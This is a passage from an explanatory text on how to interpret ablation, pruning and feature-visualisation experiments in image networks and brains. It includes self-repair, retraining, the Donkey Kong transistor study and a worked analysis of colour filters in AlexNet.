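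The same team had noticed a similar contrast in rats trained to press a lever in a certain pattern. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the rats could not produce the pattern while a drug silenced part of their motor cortex. The researchers then accidentally damaged this area in one rat and decided to destroy it completely. Ten days later, without any practice, the rat pressed the lever correctly. The researchers found the same contrast in more rats. They took the recovery as a sign that the area had never been involved, because they thought a brain could not switch to another circuit without practice.

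Otchy and colleagues could identify the remote effect in finches because they recorded from HVC. In human patients, researchers sometimes use lesion network mapping, which looks up the regions normally connected to the damaged one. Researchers disagree about how specific the resulting maps are to a patient's symptoms, and a map of normal connections does not show that activity in those regions changed.

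Image networks can fail in a similar way to the finches. In the pruning experiment on ResNeXt-101, most of the lost accuracy came from outdated normalisation statistics in later layers, not from the missing weights themselves. A large drop in accuracy right after removal can therefore make the removed parts seem more important than they were.

Remote effects can also reduce the damage. Suppose filter a feeds two filters in the next layer. One of them raises the score for "bedroom" by 6, and the other, filter c, lowers it by 4. Without filter a, both of these filters fall silent, so the score loses 6 and regains 4:

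| | Change in the "bedroom" score |
|---|---|
| Remove a and let c respond | −2 |
| Remove a but hold c at its normal output | −6 |

The difference of 4 is the immediate compensation. The smaller figure correctly measures how much the network loses without filter a, but the filter may still send a strong signal. To measure the compensation, the researcher has to hold only the suspected filters at their normal output. Freezing the whole next layer would hide the ablation completely, unless the network has shortcuts around that layer.

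Most research on this effect, known as self-repair, concerns language models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that what looks like repair is often other parts of the network ceasing to counteract the part that was removed, as with filter c. It cites earlier work that found neurons in late layers counteracting an attention head (a part that passes information between words), an effect that weakened when researchers removed the head. The usual way of measuring self-repair becomes less reliable further from the output, so compensation in earlier layers may have gone unnoticed.

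In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for backups by removing a known set of components and checking which others then become more important. For a single component a and a possible backup b, the increase is [D(ab) − D(a)] − D(b), which equals the pair interaction. On a task where GPT-2 had to supply the right name, they removed the main heads and then froze the backups. Performance fell sharply, so the backups' response had been limiting the damage. Their method agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11 of 12 further cases.

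The evidence from image models is less direct. Kousar and Zia treat the large extra damage from removing MambaVision's blocks together as the counterpart of self-repair. They conclude from their nulls that the compensation depends on what the blocks compute, not just on the size of the disturbance. But blocks that already carried the same information could produce the same result. Recording the later blocks before and after an ablation would show whether their responses change.

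In an ordinary convolutional network, information flows only forward, so removing a filter cannot change the output of other filters in the same layer or in earlier layers. So if two filters in the same layer have a positive interaction, it is not because either one has adjusted to the loss of the other.

### Relearning after the damage

Brains can also reorganise over time. Slonina and colleagues note that an animal may recover from a lesion by healing after surgery, relearning the task, using different cues or recruiting other circuits. In the monkeys, even the apparent duplicates for eye movements seem to have needed time to take over. When researchers numbed the superior colliculus and immediately stimulated the frontal eye field, the stimulation produced eye movements in only about half of cases, and the movements ended in abnormally variable places.

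Human visual cortex may also recover, at least partly, since the patients who lost part of the occipitotemporal cortex in childhood did as well on words as the comparison groups. But a comparison made after surgery cannot show whether another area took over reading or the missing tissue was never needed for it. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes the same ambiguity in recovery from permanent lesions. Some researchers take recovery as a sign that an area permits a behaviour rather than directing it. Slonina and colleagues object that other circuits could probably take over from an area that did direct it.

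Retrained networks often recover well. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from each of the two VGG-19 layers where damage did the most harm, one layer at a time. They then retrained the network, keeping the layers before the damaged one fixed. After one pass through the training images, top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses) was within a point of its original level. In another test, they repeated the removal and retraining until about 80% of a layer's filters were gone, and top-5 accuracy was still within 4 points of the original.

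Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, asked whether networks recover because engineers choose unimportant filters to remove. They compared pruning the filters with the smallest weights with pruning filters at random, and retrained the network after each layer and again at the end. The table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet when the final retraining used a tenth of the training images. In VGG-16 they pruned every convolutional layer, and in ResNet-50 only the first layer of each block:

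| Filters removed per pruned layer | VGG-16, random | VGG-16, smallest weights | ResNet-50, random | ResNet-50, smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 69% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 25% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| 50% | 56.9% | 59.3% | 68.3% | 67.7% |
| 75% | 41.5% | 43.6% | 61.7% | 61.0% |

Random pruning did nearly as well in VGG-16 and slightly better in ResNet-50. With all the training images, VGG-16 recovered to 67.0% after losing a random half of its filters and to 67.6% after losing the half with the smallest weights. Mittal and colleagues concluded that the recovery came from the network's ability to adapt and not from a good choice of filters. This ability has limits, as the results at 75% show.

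These results also explain why recovery is poor evidence that the missing filters had contributed little. VGG-16 nearly recovered after losing a random half of its filters, and it would presumably have done the same after losing the other half, which was an equally random choice. If recovery showed that the missing filters had contributed little, then neither half contributed much, which is impossible in a network that was right 69% of the time.

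The face filters are an even clearer case because their role before the damage is known. Without them, face accuracy fell from 92.54% to 30.45%. Miao and Dobs then retrained the network on both tasks with those filters permanently switched off. It recovered fully, even when they also kept the object filters off. Performance declined only on a task they left out of the retraining. When they retrained a network on faces alone, its object recognition got worse.

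Miao and Dobs conclude that these filters are "not strictly necessary". This is true in that the same architecture can learn to recognise faces without them, but the original network needed them to recognise most faces. Retraining changed the weights, so the retrained network's success does not show how the original one worked.

Other filters must have taken over, but Miao and Dobs did not identify them. They doubt that the object filters did, because removing those from the retrained network harmed object recognition about as much as before. This evidence is indirect, since a filter could serve both tasks. A more informative test would be whether removing the object filters now impairs face recognition.

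When Miao and Dobs disabled filters only at the start of retraining and then let them relearn, the network often used the same filters again. It relied on its original object filters again after either kind of retraining, and it relied more on its original face filters when retrained on both tasks than when retrained on faces alone.

### How to interpret a small drop

Removing a group of filters should clearly harm performance, as Hod and colleagues put it, if the network needs what the group does and no other group does it. A small drop may mean that either condition fails. It can also arise because later filters respond or because accuracy is too coarse a measure. These explanations predict different results in further tests:

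| Explanation for a small drop | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The network hardly uses the filter | All the tests below | Small effects throughout |
| The filter has duplicates | Remove it together with filters that have similar outputs | A much larger drop than the single drops add up to, and larger than the null |
| Later filters compensate immediately | Hold those filters at their normal outputs | A larger drop |
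| The answers survive with less support | Measure the correct class's lead over the runner-up | A smaller lead but few changed answers |

The researcher should run these tests before any retraining, because a small drop after retraining shows only that the network could learn to do without the filter.

Suppose that removing a filter for vertical edges lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, and that removing either of two other filters in the layer that produce similar maps has the same effect. If removing all three lowers accuracy by 12 points, compared with 1 point for a size-matched null, the network depends heavily on what the three filters provide, and the original filter is one of several sources of it. If removing all three lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points and the other tests also find little effect, the network probably makes little use of the filter on these images. A different set of photographs,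 or a task that depends more on vertical edges, could still give a larger drop.

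## Finding out what a filter detects

A network can depend heavily on a filter to recognize things that the filter itself does not detect. The psychologist Richard Gregory made this point about brains by comparing them to a radio. Removing a resistor may make a radio howl, but that does not mean the resistor's function is to suppress howling. Perhaps it limited the current in an amplifier, and without it some of the output leaks back into the input and grows louder on every pass. An engineer could work this out from a circuit diagram, but the howl alone shows only what the other parts do without the resistor.

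An ablated network's errors also come from its remaining parts. If a network starts classifying bedrooms as living rooms when a filter is removed, that filter may have detected beds or pillows, or it may only have supplied a steady input that kept the next layer in its normal range.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated computer chip to see how well those methods work on a system that people already understand. The chip, from a family used in the Apple I computer and the Atari game console, has 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches), and the simulation tracks every one.

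The chip's "behaviours" were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, which is closer to replacing a filter's output with a constant than to deleting the filter. They then checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first picture:

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,564 |
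| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The 186 transistors in the second row each look dedicated to a single game. If removing one stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two form a perfect double dissociation. The result cannot be due to chance, because the chip does the same thing every time.

Yet Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor helps carry a 1 into the next column of a sum, and only Donkey Kong needs that carry before it shows its first picture. Damaging the transistor stops only Donkey Kong, but a fourth game might need the carry too. The 1,564 transistors that could be damaged harmlessly are just as easy to misread, because the test covered only the start of each game.

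Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one arithmetic operation instead of running a game. Recognising a photograph of a bedroom is also a complex task. It may draw on edges, textures, colours, furniture and the layout of the room, so a failure could come from losing any of these.

Recording from the intact chip was misleading too. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors tracked brightness closely, much as a neuron in the visual system might. They knew from the chip's design that none of the five they plotted was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The two probably matched because both the transistor's activity and the brightness changed from one stage of the game to the next.

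Damage to a single transistor disables a chip far more often than damage to a single filter disables a neural network, so the proportions in the table don't apply to networks. But the chip is a clear case where neither the lesions nor the recordings led to the right answer, which people already knew.

### Photographs that excite a filter

The most common way to find what a filter detects is to run many photographs through the intact network and look at the patches that produce the filter's highest outputs. Abbasi-Asl and Yu used the top nine patches for each filter. These patches come from the extreme top of the filter's output range. Most of the outputs that affect the network's answers are lower, and the filter may respond to other things at those levels.

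The rarity of the feature matters as well. Suppose 100 patches out of 10,000 show a bed. A filter responds strongly to 80 of them, and to 240 of the patches without a bed:

| | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 80 | 20 |
| No bed | 240 | 9,660 |

The filter responds strongly to 80% of beds and to only 2.4% of everything else. If a strong response counts as 1 and a weak one as 0, its selectivity is (0.8 − 0.024) / (0.8 + 0.024), or about 0.94 out of a possible 1. But three out of four strong responses are to something other than a bed, so a later layer that used a strong response to detect beds would usually be wrong. A researcher can discover this by checking a random sample of the strong responses and the beds that the filter missed, as well as the top nine.

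Patches also contain more than one thing, so to find out which part of a picture a filter is using, researchers can trace its output back through the network to the pixels. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) did this for single channels in the deepest layers of four convolutional networks. The pictures from individual channels kept the whole scene rather than isolating one part, such as a tail. They differed in texture, colour and how strongly they showed each region. In one network tested on photographs of pets, a component common to all the channels accounted for an average of 95.9% of the energy in these pictures. In another, tested on birds, it accounted for 77.4%.

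The method may favour whole scenes, because Shu calibrated it so that the channels' pictures would add up to the original photograph. Either way, a picture of a bed traced back from one filter is weak evidence that the filter detects beds if the neighbouring filters give pictures of the same bed, so it is useful to compare the filter's picture with theirs.

### Synthesised images

A computer can also make an image to suit the filter. The procedure, called feature visualisation, resembles training with the roles reversed. In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

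1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the filter's output.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the output.
4. Repeat until the output stops rising.

The vertical-edge filter described at the start has weights of 1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and −1 on the right. If pixels can range from 0 to 1, the procedure makes the left column fully bright and the right column fully dark, which gives an output of 3. It leaves the middle column as noise, because those pixels don't affect the output. The resulting image correctly shows the pattern that activates the filter most, but the detail in its middle column is meaningless.

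A synthesised image can separate features that always occur together in photographs. If a filter responds to the folds in a quilt, the image need not include a bed. But the image may look unlike any photograph the network has processed, so the filter's response to it may be a poor guide to how the filter normally behaves. A single image can also miss some of what a filter responds to. For a filter that responds to both cat faces and car bonnets, the procedure might produce only a cat, depending on the noise it started from, so researchers need to repeat it from different starting points.

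### Matching filters to labelled concepts

Researchers who name what a filter detects by looking at pictures rely on their own judgement. Network Dissection, a method David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, instead measures how well a filter's activity matches concepts that people have marked in photographs. It compares the places where the filter's feature map is strong with the places where annotators have marked, for example, a bed.

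The usual measure of overlap is the area that two regions share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the filter responds strongly over 200 pixels, the bed covers 300, and 100 pixels belong to both. The overlap is

100 / (200 + 300 − 100) = 0.25

Scoring every filter on the same scale lets researchers report how many filters match a concept instead of showing three good examples. The score also counts misses and false alarms, which are not visible in the top patches.

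The best match can only be a concept on the list. If annotators marked beds but not folded cloth, a filter for folded cloth will probably match "bed" best. A good match also doesn't show whether later layers use the filter. For instance, in the networks Saha and colleagues studied, the directions that best predicted motion and colour hardly mattered to accuracy.

### Controlled pictures

The best way to separate two features is to vary them independently. A researcher could take photographs of rooms and edit each one into four versions, with and without a bed and with and without folded cloth. The filter's average outputs might be:

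| | Folded cloth | No folded cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 9 | 2 |
| No bed | 8 | 1 |

Adding a bed raises the filter's output by 1, and adding folded cloth raises it by 7, so the filter mainly detects folded cloth. In ordinary photographs it would look like a bed filter, because most of the folded cloth in them is on beds.

The pictures should also vary in ways that ought not to matter, such as the bed's size, position, colour and lighting. If the filter responds only to white beds on the left of the picture, "bed" is too broad a name for what it detects. Editing leaves traces, such as blurred patches where an object used to be, so the researcher should also remove other objects of about the same size and check that the filter does not respond to these traces.

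With controlled pictures, researchers can test only the alternatives they have thought of. Top patches and synthesised images are a good source of alternatives because they may suggest features the researchers would otherwise have missed. The controlled test should then use new pictures, for the same reason that researchers should not measure damage on the images they used to choose the filters.

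### Switching a filter on

All the methods so far measure what goes into a filter. To learn what its output does, a researcher can raise that output while the network processes a picture that lacks the feature, and see how the class scores change. If the filter detects beds, raising its output for a photograph of an empty room should increase the scores for "bedroom" and "youth hostel" more than those for "kitchen" or "waterfall".

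Ablating a filter shows whether the network needs it, whereas activating it shows whether it can push the network towards a particular answer. Duplicate filters, which make a filter look unimportant when it is removed, are less of a problem with activation because they are all inactive in an image of an empty room.

The prediction has to be specific, because forcing a part on can break the system. Jonas and Kording lesioned transistors by switching them on, and usually the game was either unaffected or would not start. A filter's very high output may likewise disturb an image network so badly that its answers mean little. It is safer to use values that the filter actually produces, and to raise other filters in the same layer by the same amount as a control.

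A pair of edited photographs is an even better source of values. The researcher records the filter's feature map for a room with a bed, then puts that map into the network while it processes the same room without the bed. The values are realistic and the activity is in the right place. The combination with the other filters' outputs may still never occur naturally, so the control filters remain necessary.

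### Do selective filters matter more?

In the networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, how selectively a unit responded to one class was a poor guide to how much the network needed it. They calculated the correlation between each unit's selectivity and the rise in loss when they set its output to zero. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the ten-class networks, the correlation was negative, as described earlier. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

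Zhou and colleagues replied that an average over all classes hides damage to one of them. Suppose their 365-class network classifies half the images in each class correctly. If removing a filter reduces accuracy on one class to zero, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. If removing another filter lowers accuracy on every class by half a point, overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points. The second filter looks more than three times as important, even though the network can't recognize one of its classes at all without the first. The bed filter resembles the first filter in this example.

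This answer works well for networks with hundreds of classes, but less well for the ten-class networks, where Morcos and colleagues found the clearest negative correlation. If a network that was 90% accurate could no longer recognize one of its ten classes, its accuracy would fall by about 9 points, a drop large enough to notice.

The method of removal may explain part of the negative correlation. Compare two filters in a ten-class network:

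| | Always outputs 5 | Outputs 5 on one class, 0.5 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 0 | 0.82 |
| Average change when set to zero | 5 | 0.95 |
| Average change when set to its mean | 0 | 0.81 |

Zeroing the unselective filter's outputs disturbs the network far more than zeroing the selective filter's, but replacing each filter's outputs with their mean reverses the order. Morcos and colleagues used zeros throughout. Repeating their analysis with means, or with the best constant for each filter, would show how much of the correlation comes from steady outputs.

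Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit that carries a little information about every class scores low on the selectivity index. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's output carries about an image's class, even if that information is spread over many classes. The results were similar. Both measures concern classes, but most claims about what a filter detects concern features such as curves or folded cloth, and Morcos and colleagues did not test selectivity for those.

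They also compared networks trained with and without batch normalisation. Those trained with it had much less selective feature maps, but the maps carried more information about the classes. These networks were also more robust to the removal of many maps. A network can therefore classify well with filters that each carry information about many classes. Batch normalisation also changes other aspects of training, so the comparison does not show that low selectivity made these networks robust.

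In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues separated importance from meaning more sharply by shuffling some or all of the training labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". A network can learn such labels only by memorising individual pictures. As more units were set to zero, these networks lost accuracy on their training images considerably faster than networks trained on true labels. In a network trained on completely shuffled labels, no filter can help to recognise dogs as a class, because the label "dog" has nothing to do with dogs. Removing filters from that network still causes a large drop in accuracy.

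### Activity and contribution

A filter can also be very active on a class and count against it. The first-order Taylor index (output times slope) can reveal this if a researcher applies it to a class score and keeps the sign. The result is an estimate of the filter's contribution to that score. For a photograph of a panda, two filters might give:

| Filter | Output | Change in the "panda" score per unit of output | Contribution |
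|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | −0.5 | −4 |
| Q | 2 | +3 | +6 |

Removing Q would lower the score for "panda" by about 6, and removing P would raise it by about 4. But someone who looked only at activity would pick P as the panda filter.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* builds a method on this difference. The researchers calculated how much every channel in ResNet-50 contributed to the network's top answer for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They averaged the slope over ten steps, which gives a more stable estimate than taking it at one point. They then trained a small network to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together, and did the same for channels that tend to be active together.

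For each class, the researchers chose the group most associated with it and removed that group's main channels. For the black widow spider class, removing 2% of the channels in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the classes sampled, groups based on contribution produced this selective loss with fewer channels removed than groups based on activity. The researchers used the validation images both to find the groups and to test them, so the effects may be somewhat smaller on new images.

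The researchers also kept only the chosen channels and removed the rest. The network could then classify black widows accurately, but no other class. This does not prove that the channels are sufficient for recognising black widows, because accuracy on one class counts only the images of that class. A network that labelled every picture "black widow" would score 100%. Ruling this out requires knowing how often the reduced network gives other pictures that label.

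The most surprising results came from ViT-B, a transformer with twelve blocks. The researchers studied the features that each block passes to the next. In each layer, they ran six trials with ten target classes per trial, and compared ten images of each target class with ten images of another class chosen at random. In the deeper half of the network, removing the features most active for a class hurt the other classes more than the class itself, even though these features had become better indicators of their class with depth. Removing the groups of features chosen by contribution did hurt the target class more than the others.

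The researchers suggest that these active features may oppose the class they represent, as some neurons in the visual system respond to a feature and suppress it, for instance to keep the overall signal within bounds. If so, a group could respond to pandas without the network using it to recognise them. The reversal did not appear in the inner layers that process each patch separately, where removing the active groups tended to hurt the target class, though more weakly and less reliably than removing the contribution groups.

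Shu found a case where a measure of what a filter responds to did predict its importance. The experiment used a network that can recognise the Birman, a breed of cat. For one photograph, Shu traced each channel back to the pixels and calculated the share of its energy that fell on the cat's tail. Shu then removed channels in order of this share while the network processed all the Birman test images. With 70% of the channels gone, the average probability that the network gave to "Birman" was:

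| Order of removal | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tail channels first | 0.61 |
| Random order | 0.83 |
| Tail channels last | 0.88 |

A ranking from one photograph carried over to other cats of the same breed, which would be unlikely if the channels' regional preferences were accidents of that photograph. But the experiment covers only one breed and one region, and does not show that the network uses tails. Channels that favour the tail may respond to long dark fur, which Birmans also have on other parts of the body. To check, one could rank the channels by the ears or the background instead, or test the tail ranking on photographs where the tail isn't visible. Removing true tail channels should do little harm on those photographs.

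The two studies measured different things, so they do not contradict each other. Shu ranked channels in a convolutional network by where in a picture their responses came from, while the transformer experiment ranked features by how active they were on a class. Together they suggest that what activates a filter is sometimes a good guide to how the network uses it, but that nobody can tell when without intervening on the network.

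The contribution study also traced its groups of channels back to the pixels. Two groups in ResNet-50 that were closely associated with violins detected features such as shiny wood and hands, including in pictures of other classes. Calling them "violin channels" because the network relies on them to recognize violins would repeat the mistake of the Donkey Kong transistor.

### What hypothesis does an ablation test?

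Causal abstraction, the framework of Geiger and colleagues, is a way to state a hypothesis about a network exactly. The researcher writes a simple causal model of the task, says which part of the network plays the role of each variable, and then makes matching changes to the model and the network. If the hypothesis is right, both should respond in the same way.

A simple model for the bed filter has three variables: whether the picture shows a bed, the evidence for a bedroom, and the network's answer. Each affects the next. The hypothesis is that the filter's output plays the role of the first variable. Ablating the filter makes that variable unavailable for every picture, so under this model the network should do worse on bedrooms. A drop in accuracy agrees with that prediction.

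The trouble is that many other models make the same prediction. Here are three, with what each predicts for several experiments:

| Experiment | Filter detects beds | Filter detects pillows | Filter keeps the next layer in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it, test on ordinary bedrooms | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Remove it, test on bedrooms whose beds have no pillows | Worse | No change | Worse |
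| Remove it, test on bedrooms with no bed in view | No change | No change, if no pillows are in view | Worse |
| Put its output for a bare bed into a picture of the same room without the bed | More like a bedroom | No change | No change |

The first row is the standard ablation experiment, which cannot distinguish the three explanations. It tests only whether the network's answers depend on the filter. Replacing the filter's output with its mean tests whether the answers depend on how that output varies from one picture to another. If they do, the explanation in the last column is less likely, but the test still does not show what the variation represents.

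The last row differs from the others because the experimenter sets the variable to a particular value instead of removing it. A hypothesis about what a filter detects is a hypothesis about what its values mean, so it has to pass tests that exchange one value for another. The exchange can also be reversed. If the filter's output for an empty room replaces its output for a picture of a bedroom, the network should behave as if the bed were missing, even though every other filter still responds to the bed.

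A hypothesis that passes all four tests may still have rivals that nobody has written down. For example, a filter that detects large, soft, horizontal surfaces would behave like a bed filter in every row of the table. A picture of a sofa or a billiard table would help distinguish the two.

### When the evidence supports a detection claim

A claim that a filter detects X, and that the network uses it for that, is well supported if three conditions hold:

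- **Response.** The filter responds to X across pictures that vary in other ways, and does not respond to the things that usually accompany X when they appear without it.
- **Need.** Removing the filter harms performance where the network needs X, and spares matched tasks where it does not.
- **Effect.** Activating the filter in a picture without X changes the network's answers in the way that X itself would.

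The matched tasks in the second condition should be as fragile as the tasks that need X, otherwise the result may be a resource artefact. For beds, a good match is a set of bedroom photographs with no bed in view that the intact network recognises about as often, and by about the same margin, as bedroom photographs that show one. Both sets have the same label, so a difference in damage cannot come from one class being easier than another.

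Each condition excludes explanations that the others let through:

| What the filter really does | Response | Need | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects X, and the network uses it to recognise X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detects X, but later layers ignore it | Yes | No | No |
| Detects something that usually accompanies X | No | Yes, in ordinary photographs | Often |
| Keeps later layers in their normal range | No | Perhaps | No |
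| Detects X and lowers the scores of classes with X | Yes | No, and removal may help | The opposite |
| Detects X, but has duplicates | Yes | Not when removed alone | Usually |

A large drop in accuracy fills the "Need" column only if accuracy on the matched tasks held steady. The third row shows why the response to controlled pictures matters. A filter for folded cloth could meet the other two conditions in ordinary photographs, because the network may well use folded cloth as evidence for a bedroom.

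All three conditions are matters of degree. A filter might respond to beds three times as strongly as to sofas, and removing it might harm the network's performance on bedrooms twice as much as on living rooms. It would then be fair to say that the filter responds mainly to beds and matters most for rooms that contain them, but calling it a "bed detector" would leave out too much. The report of the experiment should include the figures for the other objects, since they show how far the name can be trusted.

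The same conditions apply to a combination of filters or a set of duplicates if the researcher records, removes and activates the filters together. Each duplicate may still detect X by itself, but only the set as a whole is necessary.

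## One claim worked through: colour filters in AlexNet

Abbasi-Asl and Yu used the CAR algorithm to remove filters from AlexNet, starting with those whose removal reduced accuracy least. Colour filters made up 15 of the first 20 removed from the first layer and 14 of the first 20 removed from the second. They concluded that shape is "often first-order important for object recognition". Their earlier 2017 version of the work reported 17 colour filters for the first layer and the same 14 for the second.

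### How many colour filters does AlexNet have?

The counts mean little without the total number of colour filters in each layer, which Abbasi-Asl and Yu do not give. If three-quarters of the first layer's filters responded to colour, deleting 20 filters at random would also remove about 15 colour filters.

In *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, Flachot (2022) placed each first-layer filter from 35 separately trained copies of AlexNet on a scale from 0 degrees, where it responds only to colour, to 90 degrees, where it responds only to light and dark. With the boundary at 45 degrees, the filters fell into two groups of about the same size. This fits the network's design. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the original AlexNet on two processors, so its early layers form two parallel streams, and they noticed that one stream had specialised in colour and the other in brightness.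 In 32 of Flachot's 35 copies, this separation was greater than chance would produce. A reasonable estimate is therefore that 48 of the 96 first-layer filters are colour filters.

The number of colour filters depends on the definition used. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues studied VGG-M, which has the same number of filters as AlexNet in its first two layers, in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (2017). They averaged the image patches that most excited each filter and measured how colourful the average was. By this measure, 40% of first-layer filters and 30% of second-layer filters were selective for colour. Flachot also describes a study that found less than 15% in every layer of AlexNet and VGG-19. That would be at most 14 colour filters in AlexNet's first layer, fewer than Abbasi-Asl and Yu counted among the first 20 deletions, so Abbasi-Asl and Yu must have used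 a broader definition. The comparison is valid only if the same definition is applied to the deleted filters and to the whole layer.

### How surprising are the counts?

Suppose a layer has N filters, K of them colour filters, and someone deletes 20 at random. The probability of deleting exactly k colour filters is

C(K, k) × C(N − K, 20 − k) / C(N, 20)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding this up for every count at least as high as the one observed gives:

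| Layer and observed count | Colour filters in the layer | Expected in 20 | Probability of a count at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 15 | 38 of 96 (40%) | 7.9 | 0.0004 |
| First, 15 | 48 of 96 (50%) | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| First, 15 | 58 of 96 (60%) | 12.1 | 0.11 |
| Second, 14 | 77 of 256 (30%) | 6.0 | 0.00015 |
| Second, 14 | 128 of 256 (50%) | 10.0 | 0.051 |

If half the first layer's filters respond to colour, the expected count is 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so 15 is two and a half standard deviations above it. That is notable but not overwhelming, and 15 would be unremarkable if the layer had ten more colour filters. With 48 colour filters, the 2017 version's count of 17 would have a probability of 0.0004, so the difference of two filters between versions matters a great deal.

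These probabilities also assume random draws, whereas each greedy deletion changes the scores that decide the next one. Suppose deleting one colour filter makes its partners less useful, so that the algorithm deletes filters of the same kind in groups. With five groups of four, each equally likely to be all colour or all non-colour, the probability of 16 or more colour filters is 6/32, or 19%, compared with 0.2% for random draws from a half-colour layer. Duplicates would have the opposite effect, because deleting one raises the score of the other. We can't tell from a single run which effect was stronger. Running the algorithm on many trained copies, such as Flachot's 35, would avoid the problem, because each copy would give an independent count to compare with its own share of colour filters.

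Even if the excess is real, it concerns only the filters whose removal does the least harm. If the layer started with 48 colour filters, 33 would remain after the first 20 deletions, or 43% of the surviving filters. The deletions also reduced accuracy, which, according to the journal version, had already fallen by three points after 14 first-layer filters were removed without retraining.

### Why colour filters might go first

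The simplest explanation is that colour matters little for ImageNet's classes. Abbasi-Asl and Yu favour something close to this, but they also call the deleted colour filters redundant. That is a different explanation, because a network with redundant colour filters may still depend heavily on colour.

Redundancy alone could lead an algorithm to delete mostly colour filters. Suppose a layer has 48 colour filters that carry only 10 distinct signals, and 48 other filters that carry 40, because edges come in many angles and widths. An algorithm could delete 38 colour filters and 8 others without losing any signal. If it chose its first 20 at random from these 46 spare filters, it would delete about 16 or 17 colour filters, even if each colour signal mattered as much as each non-colour signal. Flachot's results make this redundancy plausible, since the colour filters in his networks tended to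 fall along two colour axes, although with a wide spread.

*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason not to treat units as useless just because a network can lose them with little harm. Deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, whereas deleting non-selective units clearly reduced it. Yet networks that had both kinds of unit performed better than networks that didn't.

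Colour might also matter a lot for a few classes, which overall accuracy would hide.

The fourth possibility is that deletion exaggerates the importance of the other filters. Photographs have light and dark edges almost everywhere but strong colours in fewer places, so brightness filters may have larger average outputs. Deletion removes those averages, which could raise the measured importance of brightness filters and leave colour filters at the bottom of the ranking.

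The labels "colour filter" and "shape filter" also don't cleanly separate colour from shape. Flachot found that many colour filters in AlexNet's first layer respond to opposite colours in neighbouring places, so they detect edges between colours. Such a filter can pick up the outline of a red apple against green leaves, which is shape information. A filter for fine black-and-white stripes may help the network recognise fur or cloth, which is texture. Removing colour filters first would therefore not show that shape comes first, even if colour turned out to be unimportant.

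Each possibility predicts something that a researcher could check:

| Possibility | Test | Predicted result if it is right | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matters little for these classes | Convert the test images to greyscale | Accuracy hardly falls | Measured in other networks |
| Colour filters duplicate one another | Remove all of them together, then the same number of other filters with a similar spread of outputs | The colour group's joint drop far exceeds its single drops added up, and is close to the drop for the other group | Predicted only |
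| Colour matters for a few classes | Remove the colour group and test on classes defined by colour, such as lemons and limes | A large loss on those classes and little elsewhere | Predicted only; related greyscale results exist |
| Deletion exaggerates the other filters | Score every filter again with its output set to its mean | Colour filters no longer crowd the bottom of the ranking | Predicted only |
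| Colour filters also carry shape | Set a colour-naming task against a shape-naming task | Removing colour filters harms both tasks | Predicted only |

The second test needs a null matched for the number of filters removed. If the network has two streams, removing all the colour filters would also leave the colour stream with almost no input.

The last test can be run on a network trained only to recognise objects. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports that such a network also represents colour categories, so a simple classifier could read colour names from its later layers. A second classifier could learn to name silhouettes. If colour filters serve only colour, removing them from one copy of the network and brightness filters from another should produce a double dissociation between the two tasks.

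### Taking the colour out of photographs

Rafegas and colleagues ran the greyscale test on VGG-M with a subset of ImageNet. The network's top-1 error rose from 27.5% to 51.1%, so it lost about a third of its correct answers. This is strong evidence against the idea that colour hardly matters for recognising ImageNet's thousand classes, at least in a network very similar to AlexNet.

Other networks have lost much less. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that a ResNet50 with basic training kept 92% of its accuracy in greyscale. Their test had only 16 broad categories, such as "dog" and "bird", and they mostly chose photographs that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence. A dog is easy to recognise without colour, but telling breeds apart may depend on coat colour. The easier task probably explains much of the difference,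 although the networks also differed.

Greyscale images are also unfamiliar to a network trained on colour photographs. Part of the loss may come from this, just as disabling a filter can put later layers into an unfamiliar state. Training a second network only on greyscale images would show how much useful information colour adds, but not how much the original network relied on colour.

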